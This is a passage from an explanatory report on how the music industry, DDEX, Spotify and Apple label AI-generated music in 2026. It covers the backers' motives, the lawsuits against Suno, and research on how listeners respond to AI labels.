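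Spotify's credits are narrower than the DDEX fields because its instructions to distributors allow an AI credit only for a role that was "fully AI-generated". When people and AI both contribute to a role, the artist is supposed to credit them separately. This works for a human lead singer with an AI backing singer, because there are two performances, but not for a converted voice, where one performance is partly human and partly AI. The DDEX value "Partly" would describe that vocal, but Spotify's instructions provide no credit for it.

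Our singer's AI drums would appear as an AI instrumental credit if her distributor takes part in the test. Her AI cover art would not be labeled, because the test includes only audio. Listeners using Spotify on a computer would not see the drum credit.

In an update to its announcement, Spotify reported that artists were submitting tens of thousands of AI credits a day. A single track from a song generator could have three or four credits, for the vocals, instruments, production and lyrics. If Spotify receives about as much AI music as Deezer, which counted nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October, the credits probably cover a minority of it. Spotify cautions that a track without a credit may still contain AI, because disclosure is voluntary and some distributors don't yet offer it. Suppliers also don't have to add credits to music they have already delivered.

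### How Apple's tags work

Apple has its own delivery format, with different AI categories. Its Transparency Tags, which it introduced on 4 March 2026, describe four kinds of material. 9to5Mac's *Apple Music introduces metadata tags to disclose AI-generated content* quotes the definitions from Apple's email to its partners:

- **Track**: AI generated a material portion of the sound recording.
- **Composition**: AI generated a material portion of the lyrics or another part of the composition.
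- **Artwork**: AI generated a material portion of the album's still or moving artwork.
- **Music Video**: AI generated a material portion of the visual elements.

A supplier can use several tags on one release. Apple attaches the artwork tag to the album and the track tag to the individual recording. Apple lets suppliers decide what counts as AI content, as it does with genres and credits. It has set no percentage for "material portion".

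Apple's tags are more precise about where AI was used than about how much. They would distinguish a human performance of an AI-written song, which needs only the composition tag, from an AI performance of a human-written song, which needs only the track tag. But each tag is either present or absent, so a song with AI drums can have the same track tag as a song that came entirely from Suno.

Apple Music's AI tags were optional at first. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*, Apple's specification stated that if a supplier omitted a tag, "none is assumed", so Apple can't tell from its own data whether a supplier used no AI or just didn't answer. A DDEX message can record the difference, because "None" is a value that somebody has to enter.

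The tags were also invisible to listeners at first. RouteNote (2026) reported that in August 2026 Apple told suppliers it would require the tags and show them as "Made With AI" later in the year. In its October specification, Apple (2026) added a fifth value, "Persona", for an artist who appears as a photorealistic human who does not exist. This value describes the artist's public image, so it could apply even if the artist's recordings contain no AI.

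### One single under three schemes

The table compares what each scheme would record about the singer's single. The DDEX column follows LabelGrid's rules.

| Part of the single | July 2026 labels | DDEX fields | Apple's tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lead vocal | No separate entry | Vocal credit: None | No entry |
| AI drums | AI-Assisted, or AI-Generated if the drums are "key" | Drum credit: GenerativeAI, All; recording: Partly | Track, if the drums are a "material portion" |
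| AI cover art | Not covered | Image: All | Artwork |
| Single as a whole | One icon on the track | Release: All | Up to two tags |

The July label for a guitar-led song like this one is more likely to be "AI-Assisted", because the guitar and perhaps the bass are the primary instruments. If she had made a dance track, the same AI drums could easily have made the label "AI-Generated". The DDEX values and Apple's tags would probably be the same for both songs.

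The DDEX credits contain the most detail. A service could use them to write "AI drums" under the title, which is more informative than any of the icons and takes up hardly more space. But if it ignored the credits and showed only the value for the release, listeners would learn less than they would from the July icon.

### Turning detailed fields into two labels

A service that already receives the DDEX values would often mislabel recordings if it used the obvious rule to produce the July icons from them automatically: "AI-Generated" for "All", "AI-Assisted" for "Partly" and no icon for "None".

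Take again the six-part song, with its 64 combinations of human and AI work. Under LabelGrid's rules, and with the same reading of the July labels as before, they sort as follows:

| Value for the track | Correct label: AI-Generated | Correct label: AI-Assisted | Correct label: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Partly | 33 | 9 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rule gives the correct label for 25 of the 64 combinations (15 + 9 + 1). Most of the errors are among the 33 combinations in which AI supplied a leading part but not the whole song, such as an AI singer with a human band. LabelGrid would send "Partly" for that track and the rule would produce "AI-Assisted", but the July definition requires "AI-Generated". The single combination in the top right corner is a human performance of a song that AI wrote. It needs no label, but the rule would produce "AI-Generated".

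The rule would be right about tracks that came entirely from a song generator, which are probably the largest group by far. Its mistakes would affect musicians who mix human and AI work, for whom the eight organisations created a second label.

A better rule would use the credits and label a track "AI-Generated" if "GenerativeAI" has the lead vocal credit. The credits would have to separate lead from backing singers, but the AI credit in LabelGrid's example is just "Vocalist". Version 4.3 of the DDEX format has a field for whether a recording contains a foreground vocal, which could help when there is only one singer. A rule for instruments is harder to write, because a drum credit doesn't show whether the drums are "key" to the song.

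Apple's tags are even less suited to this purpose. The track tag could correspond to either July label, and some "AI-Assisted" tracks would have no tag because their AI use is too minor to count as "material".

A simpler option would be to add a field for the July label itself and let the supplier choose. A service could then compare that choice with the credits and query a track labeled "AI-Assisted" whose credits list an AI lead singer. The drawback is one more question on the form, about a definition that many artists will find unclear.

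Neither the eight organisations nor DDEX, Spotify or Apple appears to have published how the July labels map to the existing fields by early December 2026. RouteNote, a distributor that worked on the DDEX standard with Spotify, compared the labels with Apple's tags in July, but noted only that Apple's tags also cover songwriting, artwork and videos.

### What the backers still had to build

In the July announcement, IFPI and its partners committed to working with streaming services, distributors, aggregators (companies that collect recordings from many suppliers for delivery) and standards bodies on "industry-wide implementation". They gave no date beyond "the near future" and did not specify a field name or wording for forms. Helen Smith, who heads IMPALA, the European association of independent music companies, called the labels an "important initial step towards a provenance system".

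Before a July icon can appear routinely on a service, distributors have to add the question to their forms, someone has to define a field or a conversion rule, and each service has to read the result and display it. iMusician, another distributor, told artists that the scheme would be difficult to implement without consistent metadata across the industry. DiMA, the streaming services' trade association, stressed that its members depend on their suppliers for the information.

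DDEX does not appear to have added the labels to its standard. Its list of the terms that messages may contain, *Current allowed value sets* (2025), dates from 22 December 2025, more than six months before the announcement. DDEX introduced the ContainsAI values in version 006 of that list and recorded no change to them in the next five versions. It has begun to define common terms for real-world uses of AI, and these could eventually include the two labels.

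Distributors have changed some of their published material since July, mostly to explain the proposal or Apple's rules. RouteNote advises artists to keep track of where they use AI and to declare it accurately. Such notes are useful under any of the schemes, since a musician who has written down "AI drums, AI cover" can answer whichever question a distributor asks. Spotify says that, alongside its own credits, it is helping to develop a wider labelling standard that would give listeners the same information on every service.

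The July definitions came into use sooner for the Australian charts, where ARIA can apply them without displaying an icon.

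## The eight organisations and their reasons

Five of the eight organisations behind the July 2026 labels are trade bodies for record companies. The other three represent performers, other music professionals and a wider range of creative workers, whose interests don't always match the companies'. The table gives each organisation's members and the main reason its leader offered for the labels. Most of the figures come from the joint announcement. IMPALA's *Music community introduces new labelling programme to distinguish generative AI* (2026) provides the figure for the European independents.

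| Organisation | Whom it represents | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| IFPI | More than 8,000 record companies worldwide | Fans want to know whether and how artists used AI |
| RIAA | Several hundred US record companies | The same, in a joint statement with IFPI |
| American Association of Independent Music (A2IM) | Over 600 independent US record companies | Fans' trust depends on knowing "what's real" |
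| Worldwide Independent Network (WIN) | Trade associations for thousands of independent music businesses | Fans deserve transparency |
| IMPALA | Over 6,000 independent music companies in Europe | A first step towards a provenance system |
| Recording Academy | 30,000 songwriters, performers, producers and engineers | Artists can explain how they use AI |
| SAG-AFTRA | About 160,000 US performers and broadcasters, including singers | Fans deserve to know, and performers deserve protection |
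| Human Artistry Campaign | More than 180 organisations in 34 countries | Honesty towards fans |

These memberships overlap. WIN connects independent trade associations, and the Human Artistry Campaign is a coalition whose members range from songwriters and publishers to photographers and athletes. The Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, signed the announcement as "The Grammys".

Most of the leaders wrote about listeners, but Harvey Mason jr., who heads the Recording Academy, wrote mainly about artists. He wants artists to be able to tell the story of how and when they use AI, which would make a label more like a credit than a warning. Spotify's AI Credits suit that purpose better than the July icons because the credits show what AI was used for.

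Helen Smith of IMPALA hoped that the industry would embrace a provenance system as a "quality mark". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, called transparency essential but "only the beginning". He repeated the union's position that nobody should use AI to replace, imitate or exploit artists without consent and fair pay. The AI labels do not provide for consent or fair pay.

### The stated argument

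Put together, the backers' statements amount to roughly this argument:

1. Fans want to know whether a recording involves AI.
2. They can't reliably tell by ear.
3. AI tracks are arriving in growing numbers.
4. Artists should remain free to use AI.
5. So the industry should label AI use, not forbid it.

IFPI and the RIAA rely most heavily on the first premise, that fans want to know. SAG-AFTRA and the Human Artistry Campaign make a slightly different claim, that fans *deserve* to know. A survey can show what fans want, but a duty to be honest with them would exist even if few of them asked.

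An icon would add little if listeners could hear whether a recording was AI-generated, but none of the eight organisations said outright in July that listeners cannot. Ian Harrison of A2IM came closest when he linked trust to knowing what is real. In its coverage, Music Business Worldwide cited the usual evidence, a survey for Deezer in which 97% of listeners failed to tell AI songs from human ones.

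To support the third premise, IFPI and its partners cited figures reported by Deezer and Apple for AI music's share of uploads, which is far higher than its share of listening.

The fourth premise explains why there are two labels, since one label would be enough to mark wholly AI tracks. Mason and Mitch Glazier of the RIAA rely on it most. Glazier told the Wall Street Journal that plenty of fans are happy to hear AI music if they can tell when a real person is involved, and that artists who want to use AI should be able to. "Transparency is just the best way to have it both ways," Glazier added. The public may be less comfortable than the industry with artists using AI. In BPI's *New survey reveals UK fans want greater transparency over AI generated music* (2025), only 48.6% of respondents agreed that artists should be able to use AI tools while staying in control.

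The argument supports disclosure, but it doesn't support making disclosure voluntary. If fans deserve to know about AI, they deserve to know even when a track's makers would rather not tell them. The organisations did not explain in their announcement why they made the scheme voluntary. One likely reason is that trade bodies can't compel streaming services to display an icon, or uploaders who aren't members to declare anything. The organisations did say the labels would support compliance with "evolving requirements across jurisdictions", so they expected some governments to require disclosure anyway.

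### Earlier calls for labels

WIN had asked for labels two years earlier. IMPALA's *Worldwide independent music community calls for joined-up approach on GenAI* (2024) announced principles that WIN had drawn up for the independent sector. According to WIN's *Principles for Generative AI*, any content made with "full or partial AI input" needs clear labelling. This requirement is broader than the July scheme because it has no exception for lyrics or artwork. WIN also asked AI developers to get explicit permission before training on music and to pay for using it.

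In Britain, the demand for labels grew out of a dispute over copyright. The government had proposed letting AI companies train on music without permission unless the rights holder opted out. The BPI, which represents British record companies, opposed the plan and published a survey in April 2025 as part of its campaign against it. Of the more than 1,750 music listeners surveyed, 81.5% wanted labels on music made solely by AI.

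The BPI raised the issue again three months later, during the argument about the Velvet Sundown. RouteNote quoted Sophie Jones, the BPI's chief strategy officer, calling for clear labelling of content "solely generated by AI" and new legal duties requiring AI companies to be transparent. Several people in the industry told the Guardian, in a report excerpted on Slashdot, that listeners didn't know which music was AI-generated because streaming services had no legal obligation to identify it. By May 2026 the government had abandoned its copyright plan, and Complete Music Update (2026) reported that the BPI wanted ministers to concentrate on transparency and labelling instead.

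The major record companies were meanwhile pressing the streaming services directly. According to Ingham's June 2026 essay *Label The Slop*, Dennis Kooker of Sony Music made labelling by the services his central demand in March, at the launch of IFPI's annual report. "Transparency shouldn't be optional," Kooker said. Hiroki Totoki, chief executive of the parent company Sony Group, later confirmed that Sony Music was seeking an industry-wide standard. The scheme IFPI announced four months after Kooker's speech is voluntary.

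Tim Ingham, who founded Music Business Worldwide, heard a song in a clothes shop and looked up the artist, Sunlashed. Deezer tagged the act as AI-generated, but Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music did not label it. Ingham argued that the services should put an AI marker on the track itself, as they do for explicit lyrics, because few listeners open the credits. He called any label that depends on the uploader an "honesty box", which the people with the most to hide will ignore. A month later, the eight organisations proposed a visible marker but still relied on uploaders to disclose their use of AI.

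Ingham described a stalemate in which the services and distributors each told the other to do the labelling. The July proposal gives each side a task but makes both optional, so the stalemate could continue.

In its Digital Music Plan, also from June 2026, IMPALA (2026) asked for a system that shows a recording's "provenance", meaning its source. The system would distinguish artists signed to a record company, artists who release their own music, library music and AI-generated music, and would name the AI tool. IMPALA compares this to provenance in food and wine. The July scheme's pair of icons covers only the AI part of that list and does not identify the tool, so Smith's description of the scheme as an "initial step" seems right. IMPALA intends to review progress on the whole plan after twelve months.

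### Protecting the royalty pool

The July announcement does not mention royalty pools, lawsuits or licensing deals. The backers' interests in all three are well documented elsewhere, but the claim that those interests shaped the labels is an inference.

Because streaming services pay from a shared pool, every play of an AI track slightly reduces what other rights holders receive. Universal Music Group, one of the three major record companies, has tried to prevent this by contract. In a 2026 memo reported by Music Business Worldwide, its chief executive, Lucian Grainge, wrote that Universal's agreements with services keep "AI slop" out of the royalty pools that pay its artists and songwriters. Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, says in Billboard's *UMG’s Chief Digital Officer Talks Udio Deal, Suno Lawsuit* that TikTok had earlier proposed paying for users' AI-generated music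 on the same basis as artists' recordings, and that Universal refused because this would dilute the artists' pool. Universal withdrew its music from TikTok in 2024.

Such provisions evidently don't apply everywhere. Boles (2026) reports in *Apple fights Suno deposition demand ahead of December 1 hearing* that Apple told a US court it "does not currently exclude AI-generated content from its royalty pool".

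IMPALA links labels to money most openly. It calls on services to block music made with unlicensed AI tools. Music from licensed tools would carry a label, and services would exclude it from royalty pools and recommendations. IMPALA says labelling is "more than an identification exercise" because the industry must also decide how to treat the music it identifies.

To exclude AI tracks from a royalty pool, a service needs a definition it can use to identify them, and the July labels provide one. ARIA already uses that definition to decide which recordings can enter its charts, and a service could use it to decide which ones earn royalties. None of the eight organisations proposed this in July, and a voluntary label would be a poor basis for it, since uploaders would lose money by labelling their tracks honestly.

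The sums now at stake are probably small. If AI music's share of plays on Spotify matched Apple's figure of less than 0.5%, AI tracks would have taken at most about $55 million of Spotify's payments for 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *As recorded music revenues hit $31.7B globally* puts worldwide recorded music revenue that year at $31.7 billion. Boles reports that Nash told investors in March 2026 that Universal saw no sign of AI dilution being a material revenue problem. So if the royalty pool was a motive, the organisations were more likely worried about how much AI music people will play in future.

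### Setting human recordings apart

Ingham argues more bluntly that record companies want AI labels "in all likelihood" because the labels make people less keen to listen, and that streaming services resist them for the same reason. He cites experiments in which listeners responded less strongly to music when they believed AI had composed it. If people respond the same way outside experiments, AI labels would favour the human-made catalogues that record companies own.

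This is Ingham's reading of the companies' motives, and no executive has confirmed it. It fits the "AI-Assisted" label less well than the other one. "AI-Assisted" would appear on recordings by the companies' own artists, which would also lose listeners if any mention of AI puts people off. A record company that only wanted to discourage listening to AI music would have had little reason to propose this second label.

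Still, some backers have said they want labels to raise the standing of human music. IMPALA expects its provenance system to help "identify, promote and celebrate genuine music in a sea of content" and to make independent companies more visible. IFPI's *MITE 2026* (2026), published in September, presents the July labels alongside new chart rules for AI recordings. IFPI argues that the labels and rules together support innovation and transparency while ensuring that human artistry is "recognised, rewarded and protected".

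This gives the backers a commercial reason to prefer a prominent icon to a line in the credits. Their concern for listeners can still be sincere, just as an organic farmer can believe that shoppers have a right to know how their food was grown and also expect the label to increase sales.

### The lawsuits against Suno

Universal and Sony are suing Suno for training its models on their recordings without permission. The RIAA coordinates the case, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno, sued by major labels, says ‘transparency is important’*. The RIAA is also one of the two leading organisations behind the AI labels, which would appear on tracks made by Suno's customers.

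The first suit, from June 2024, covers 560 recordings, so damages could reach $84 million at the legal maximum of $150,000 for each work. The companies then tried to add many more recordings, but the judge said these belonged in a separate case. PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports that they filed one on 18 September 2026 over another 60,202 recordings. This raises the theoretical maximum by about $9 billion. The companies allege that Suno found a roundabout way to train its newest models on unlicensed music, according to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026). Suno has asked the court to pause the second case until it rules on fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

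Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts applying it consider whether the copying harms the market for the original, so the number of AI tracks on streaming services, and how often people play them, could become evidence. Houghton (2026), in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music*, reports that Universal and Sony asked a court in October to make the distributor DistroKid disclose how much AI music it delivers. Boles adds that their demand covers the tracks DistroKid has flagged as AI.

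If suppliers used the July labels widely, the companies would have more records of this kind. But there is no evidence that the backers designed the labels for use in court, and the labels would not be very useful there because neither identifies the AI tool. "AI-Generated" would not link a track to Suno, for example. Apple has already given both sides a more useful list of tracks that its own software identified as Suno's, with play counts.

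The royalty provisions could weaken the companies' case. Suno argues that if the majors' contracts keep AI music out of the royalty pools, AI tracks can't reduce what the majors earn. It also accuses them of copyright misuse, alleging that they use their catalogues as leverage to extract anti-AI terms from streaming services. To test these claims, Suno wants Apple to testify about its licensing talks with Universal and Sony and what it has told them or the RIAA about Suno. Apple objected, and a federal magistrate judge was due to hear the dispute on 1 December 2026.

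### Licensing deals with AI companies

The same record companies also make money from AI music. Warner Music Group joined the first suit against Suno, then settled in November 2025 and became Suno's licensing partner. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that Suno was training on licensed music under that agreement by September 2026. Universal has a deal with Suno's rival, Udio, while Sony is in litigation with both Suno and Udio.

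In May 2026 Universal and Spotify agreed on a tool that will let fans make AI covers and remixes of songs by participating artists. The music blogger Wieduwilt reports that Spotify will sell it as an extra for Premium subscribers and that the artists will share the revenue. Victoria Oakley of IFPI told Music Business Worldwide in March that the industry had about a dozen AI licensing arrangements, and urged governments not to undercut them with new copyright exceptions or compulsory licences.

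These deals give record companies a practical reason to support Glazier's "both ways". A company that licenses its recordings to an AI generator can hardly campaign against all AI music. The deals may also explain why the July labels don't show whether an AI tool was trained with permission. A track made with a fully licensed generator gets the same icon as one made with a generator that the majors are suing. That difference is decisive in IMPALA's plan. But a label based on it would have forced the three majors to agree about Suno while one was its partner and the other two were suing it. The backers haven't said this last point, which is inferred from the companies' positions.

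Many artists and musicians make the separate complaint that the companies license their work to AI firms without asking or paying them. The Line of Best Fit's *Global coalition demands consent in music industry AI agreements* (2026) reports an open letter from 29 organisations representing artists, songwriters and managers. The organisations said some artists had learned by letter that their work was already part of an AI deal. The American Federation of Musicians has sued Universal and Warner for licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*.

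Against this background, SAG-AFTRA's insistence on consent and pay seems to be a substantive addition to the joint announcement. Record companies and performers can agree that listeners should know when a recording uses AI while disagreeing about who controls that use and who profits from it. The AI labels were probably easier to agree on because they leave both questions open.

ARIA drew a similar distinction when it endorsed the labels. Its chief executive, Annabelle Herd, said that labelling gives fans transparency, but that creators need a working copyright system to secure consent and payment, including when AI companies train on their work (ARIA, 2026). The Italian trade body FIMI and Germany's BVMI also published the joint announcement.

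### Who was not among the eight

No streaming service or specialist distributor joined the announcement, although the scheme can't reach listeners without them. No AI company joined either. DiMA, the streaming services' association, said it looked forward to receiving "more detailed and accurate AI metadata", but did not explain why its members were not among the backers or whether they would use the labels. Suno said that it believed in transparency and that artists and platforms should decide how to handle the issue. It did not say whether it had been invited to take part.

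Spotify may be absent because it earlier objected to sorting songs into "AI" and "not AI", although the second July label partly addresses that objection. Ingham suggests that distributors have a commercial reason to stay out, since a distributor that marked its customers' music as AI-made could lose them to a rival that did not. He cites an estimate that DistroKid delivered about three-quarters of the most popular AI tracks. A common standard would reduce the risk of losing customers, but only if most distributors enforced it.

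The eight also include no organisation dedicated to songwriters or music publishers. Both groups had some indirect representation, since the Human Artistry Campaign includes both and the Recording Academy has songwriter members. The absence of dedicated bodies is consistent with the decision to leave out composition, but either could have led to the other. No songwriters' or publishers' body appears to have publicly explained their absence.

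The American Federation of Musicians was missing too, although its members play instruments for a living and the label depends partly on whether people or AI performed the instrumental parts.

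## What listeners want and how labels affect them

IFPI and the RIAA justified the July 2026 labels by saying that fans want to know whether a recording uses AI, but IFPI cited no survey of listeners in the announcement. Surveys by others largely support the claim. Whether listeners would benefit from the information is harder to establish, because a label can have several effects. It can help people choose what to play, lower their opinion of a recording even though the sound is unchanged, or make them trust unlabeled recordings. Researchers have often tested the effect on opinion, but have seldom tested the effect on choice and have hardly studied trust.

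### What people say they want

The most widely quoted survey is the one the research company Ipsos ran for Deezer. From 6 to 10 October 2025, Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. It used quotas to make the samples representative of each country. Wendel reports some results for all 9,000 people and others only for the 6,791 who stream music.

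| View of wholly AI-generated music | Share | Group |
|---|---|---|
| It should have a clear label | 80% | Everyone |
| I want to know if my service recommends it | 73% | Streaming users |
| I would listen at least once, out of curiosity | 66% | Streaming users |
| I would like to filter it out | 45% | Streaming users |
| I would skip it without listening | 40% | Streaming users |
| It should not be in the main charts | 52% | Everyone |
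| Charts should treat it the same as other music | 11% | Everyone |
| It should earn less than human-made music | 69% | Everyone |
| It threatens musicians' livelihoods | 70% | Everyone |

Nearly half of respondents (46%) thought AI could help them discover more music they like, while 51% expected more low-quality, generic songs and 64% feared a loss of creativity. About two-thirds (65%) opposed letting AI companies train music generators on copyrighted material.

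Many more people want a label than would use it to avoid AI music, since someone can want to know how a track was made and still play it. But agreeing with a survey question about labels takes little effort, so the 80% figure probably overstates how many people would look for one.

The survey also covered only "100% AI-generated" music, so it doesn't show whether people want labels on recordings by a human band with an AI singer, which count as "AI-Generated" under the July definitions, or on "AI-Assisted" recordings. Deezer has a commercial interest in the answer. The BPI, which also had an interest, found almost the same figure, 81.5%, in its British survey.

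In a September 2025 survey by the entertainment data company Luminate, 44% of Americans said they would be less interested in music made with generative AI, and 24% said they would be more interested (*Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music*). The remaining third or so didn't mind either way. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that the gap between the first two groups widened from 13 to 20 percentage points during 2025. Interest fell most among the youngest people, although older people were still the least interested.

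### What the 97% figure measures

Ipsos also gave its 9,000 participants a listening test, and 97% of them failed. They heard three tracks, two by AI and one by people, and had to decide whether each was fully AI-generated. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. News reports often shorten the result to "97% can't tell AI music from human music", but 97% is the share of participants who failed the test, not the share of songs they misjudged.

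Deezer did not explain how it scored the test, but participants most likely had to get all three tracks right to pass. Someone who flipped a coin for each track would pass with a probability of (1/2)³, or 12.5%, so 87.5% of coin-flippers would fail. Under that rule, the 97% failure rate means that participants' answers were correct between 3% of the time, if everyone who failed got all three tracks wrong, and about 68% of the time, if everyone who failed got two right.

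Only 3% passed, though, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing. At least one of the tracks must have misled people, which can easily happen in a test with so few tracks. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), about 80% of the listeners asked to classify a calm human-composed track thought it was AI, and 77% thought its AI counterpart was human.

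Experiments with more tracks give a better idea of how well people can tell AI songs from human ones. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played 308 listeners pairs of songs, one AI and one human. The AI songs came from Suno users' posts on Reddit, and the human songs were recordings by independent artists from before Suno existed. Listeners could pick either song as the AI one, or answer "both", "neither" or "can't tell".

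When listeners picked one song, they were right 60% of the time. Their accuracy was 53% for randomly matched pairs, no better than chance, but 66% for songs in a similar style and 75% for similar songs with lyrics. They picked a single song in only 57% of their answers, so about a third of all answers were correct (0.57 × 0.60 ≈ 0.34). People using a streaming service have a harder task than these listeners, because the service doesn't play a similar human song for comparison.

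Musical training doesn't make AI-generated music easy to identify. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, asked 71 musically trained people whether short melodies were by a human, by AI or by both together. The listeners recognised 45% of the human melodies, compared with 33% expected by chance, and did little better than chance on the others. These were bare melodies, without the voices that many of Figueiredo's listeners relied on.

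Lingelbach (2025) played 12 full tracks to 57 people, who had the most trouble identifying music made by humans and AI together. So the labels' backers are right that many listeners need to be told when AI was used, and the need may be greatest for mixed recordings, where the July definitions are least clear.

### Does the label change people's opinion of the music?

To isolate the effect of a label, researchers play everyone the same audio and vary only what they say about it. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* drew the industry's attention to one such experiment in May 2026. For that experiment, published as *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, Wu and Holmes (2026) played eight one-minute instrumental clips to 300 American adults. Humans composed four of the clips and AI software composed the other four. During each clip the screen showed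 either "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", and half of these labels were false.

Participants imagined a story during 57% of the clips labeled as human and 50% of those labeled as AI. On a six-point scale, they rated how engaging the story was at an average of 3.42 with the human label and 3.23 with the AI label, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. Ratings of how enjoyable and moving the music was followed a similar pattern. Whether a human or AI had actually composed the piece made no significant difference, so human music falsely labeled as AI also scored lower.

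Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, found a somewhat larger effect with 178 listeners and 76 AI-generated instrumental tracks. They told one group that AI had made the music and another that it came from film soundtracks. On a five-point scale, liking averaged 2.88 in the AI group and 3.18 in the soundtrack group. Emotional intensity was 23 and 29 out of 100, respectively.

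Some of that gap may be due to the word "soundtrack", which suggests a professional production as well as a human composer. When Stammer and colleagues accounted for variation between listeners, including their general attitudes to AI, the estimated difference in liking fell only from 0.30 to 0.21 but was no longer statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.43). The estimate is too imprecise to show that the label had no effect.

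Several other experiments found no penalty:

- Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2026), in *Moral echoes*, told 400 people that either a musician or an AI model had created and performed three songs. The difference had no significant effect on liking or on any of the emotions they measured.
- In *Understanding Listener Perceptions*, 152 people heard AI and human music with correct labels, false labels or none. Between 53% and 63% of each group rated the human music as more effective at producing the intended emotion, and the groups did not differ significantly.
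- Suqi Chia and colleagues in Singapore gave 64 students eight pop excerpts made with Suno and said that humans had composed half of them. As Hedrih (2025), in *An “AI” label fails to trigger negative bias*, reports, the students felt *more* happiness, interest, awe and energy when they thought that a song was by AI.

Fleckenstein and colleagues' results are the most informative of these because their sample was the largest. When the description of the creator was neutral, people who believed that AI had made a song liked it about 4 points less on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval from 10 points less to 2 points more). They also gave similarly lower ratings for beauty, creativity and feeling moved. The experiment could reliably detect a small-to-medium effect, but not one as small as Wu and Holmes found. Together, the studies seem to fit a small average penalty better than a large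 one or none.

The penalty may depend on genre, but the evidence is inconsistent. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) found no penalty in an experiment with electronic dance music. In another experiment, with both pop and electronic dance music, it found a penalty mainly among pop listeners. An earlier study that Stammer and colleagues describe found a penalty for classical music but not for electronic music, but they found no such difference across the 15 styles they tested. The students in Chia's study preferred pop songs with the AI label.

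None of these experiments reports how long people chose to listen. Wu and Holmes played each clip for a full minute, and Chia's excerpts lasted 30 seconds. It is therefore unknown whether an AI icon would make people skip a track sooner, which probably matters most to streaming services and artists.

### How people use the information

A label can affect what people do with a song even if it doesn't change how much they enjoy it. Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe tested this in *Liking Without Endorsing*. Before listening, people expected to enjoy AI music less. According to the University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026), 88% said they preferred human-made music, but after listening for up to a minute, they rated the same song equally highly under either label. They were still 15–25% less willing to endorse the song when it was labeled AI, for example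 by replaying or sharing it.

Edelblum and Poe also ran the comparison with writing, and people still rated the AI version lower after reading it. They think music is different because it produces an immediate emotional response, which leaves less room for thoughts about the author.

Friedrichsen and colleagues played listeners either human-made or AI-generated songs and told only some of them which they were hearing. On average, people said they were more likely to listen again to the AI songs than to the human ones. Telling listeners how a song was made reduced both their intention to listen again and the amount they would pay to hear it. The article does not give the size of either drop.

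These results are the best evidence that labels help people make choices. A listener who enjoys an AI song but would rather spend money on a human musician can act on that preference only if they know which songs are AI-generated. The Deezer survey suggests that many people have this preference, since 69% wanted AI music to earn less.

Stated intentions don't reliably predict what people do on a streaming service. Much listening happens in the background, from playlists that the listener didn't choose track by track, and few people will check for a label while doing something else. Labels would probably have more effect if people could set a filter once instead of checking each track.

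### Trust in unlabelled music

The organisations behind the labels often mention trust. Labelling AI tracks might make listeners more confident that unlabelled tracks are made by humans. No experiment appears to have tested this for music, but results from a third group in Stammer's study provide a hint.

That group was told that the tracks were a mix of human and AI music, and had to guess the origin of each one. Their average liking rating was 2.87, almost identical to the 2.88 from people who knew that all the tracks were by AI. So suspecting that music is by AI may reduce liking as much as an AI label does. If so, listeners already like human musicians' work less when they are unsure of its origin, and a label they trusted could prevent this.

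There are other explanations. Guessing where each track came from probably makes people listen for faults, which they don't normally do. This group preferred the tracks they rated as more human, but they may have assumed a track was human because they liked it.

Whether such trust would be justified depends on how many AI tracks have a label. Suppose that a share *a* of recordings are AI-generated and that a share *d* of those are labelled. The proportion of AI among the unlabelled recordings is then

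*a*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *ad*).

If 40% of new recordings are AI-generated and half of those are labelled, a quarter of the unlabelled recordings are still AI-generated. Labelling 90% of the AI recordings would reduce that share to about 6%. But AI accounts for only about 1% of streams, so when people play an unlabelled track, it is almost certainly human-made, however many AI tracks are labelled. Trust is therefore mainly a problem for people looking for new or obscure music, and a partial scheme could make them too confident that unlabelled tracks are human-made.

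### A preference or a prejudice?

If an AI label makes people think less of identical audio, they may care where music comes from. A song can be a message from one person to another, and listeners may reasonably get less from it if nobody meant anything by it. Wu and Holmes found some support for this. Participants saw less intention to communicate in pieces with the AI label, and those who saw less intention also imagined fewer stories.

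People also care about the maker when AI isn't involved. In the experiment by Fleckenstein and colleagues, describing a musician as having mistreated aspiring artists lowered liking by about 8 points out of 100, twice the estimated effect of AI. Few would say those listeners had misheard the song. Some participants in Stammer's study objected to AI music on similar grounds, such as harm to musicians or training on their work without consent. On this view, the label gives people information they value, and the lower rating is part of an informed judgement.

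The penalty could also reflect a prejudice against anything labeled "AI". In *Understanding Listener Perceptions*, 32 of the 34 people who preferred the calm AI track believed a human had composed it. MIT Media Lab's *What Listeners Feel vs. What They Say* reports that participants in the same study were often more moved by music they thought was by a person, even when it wasn't. If people enjoy AI music until they learn what it is, a label may spoil music they would have liked without helping them find anything better.

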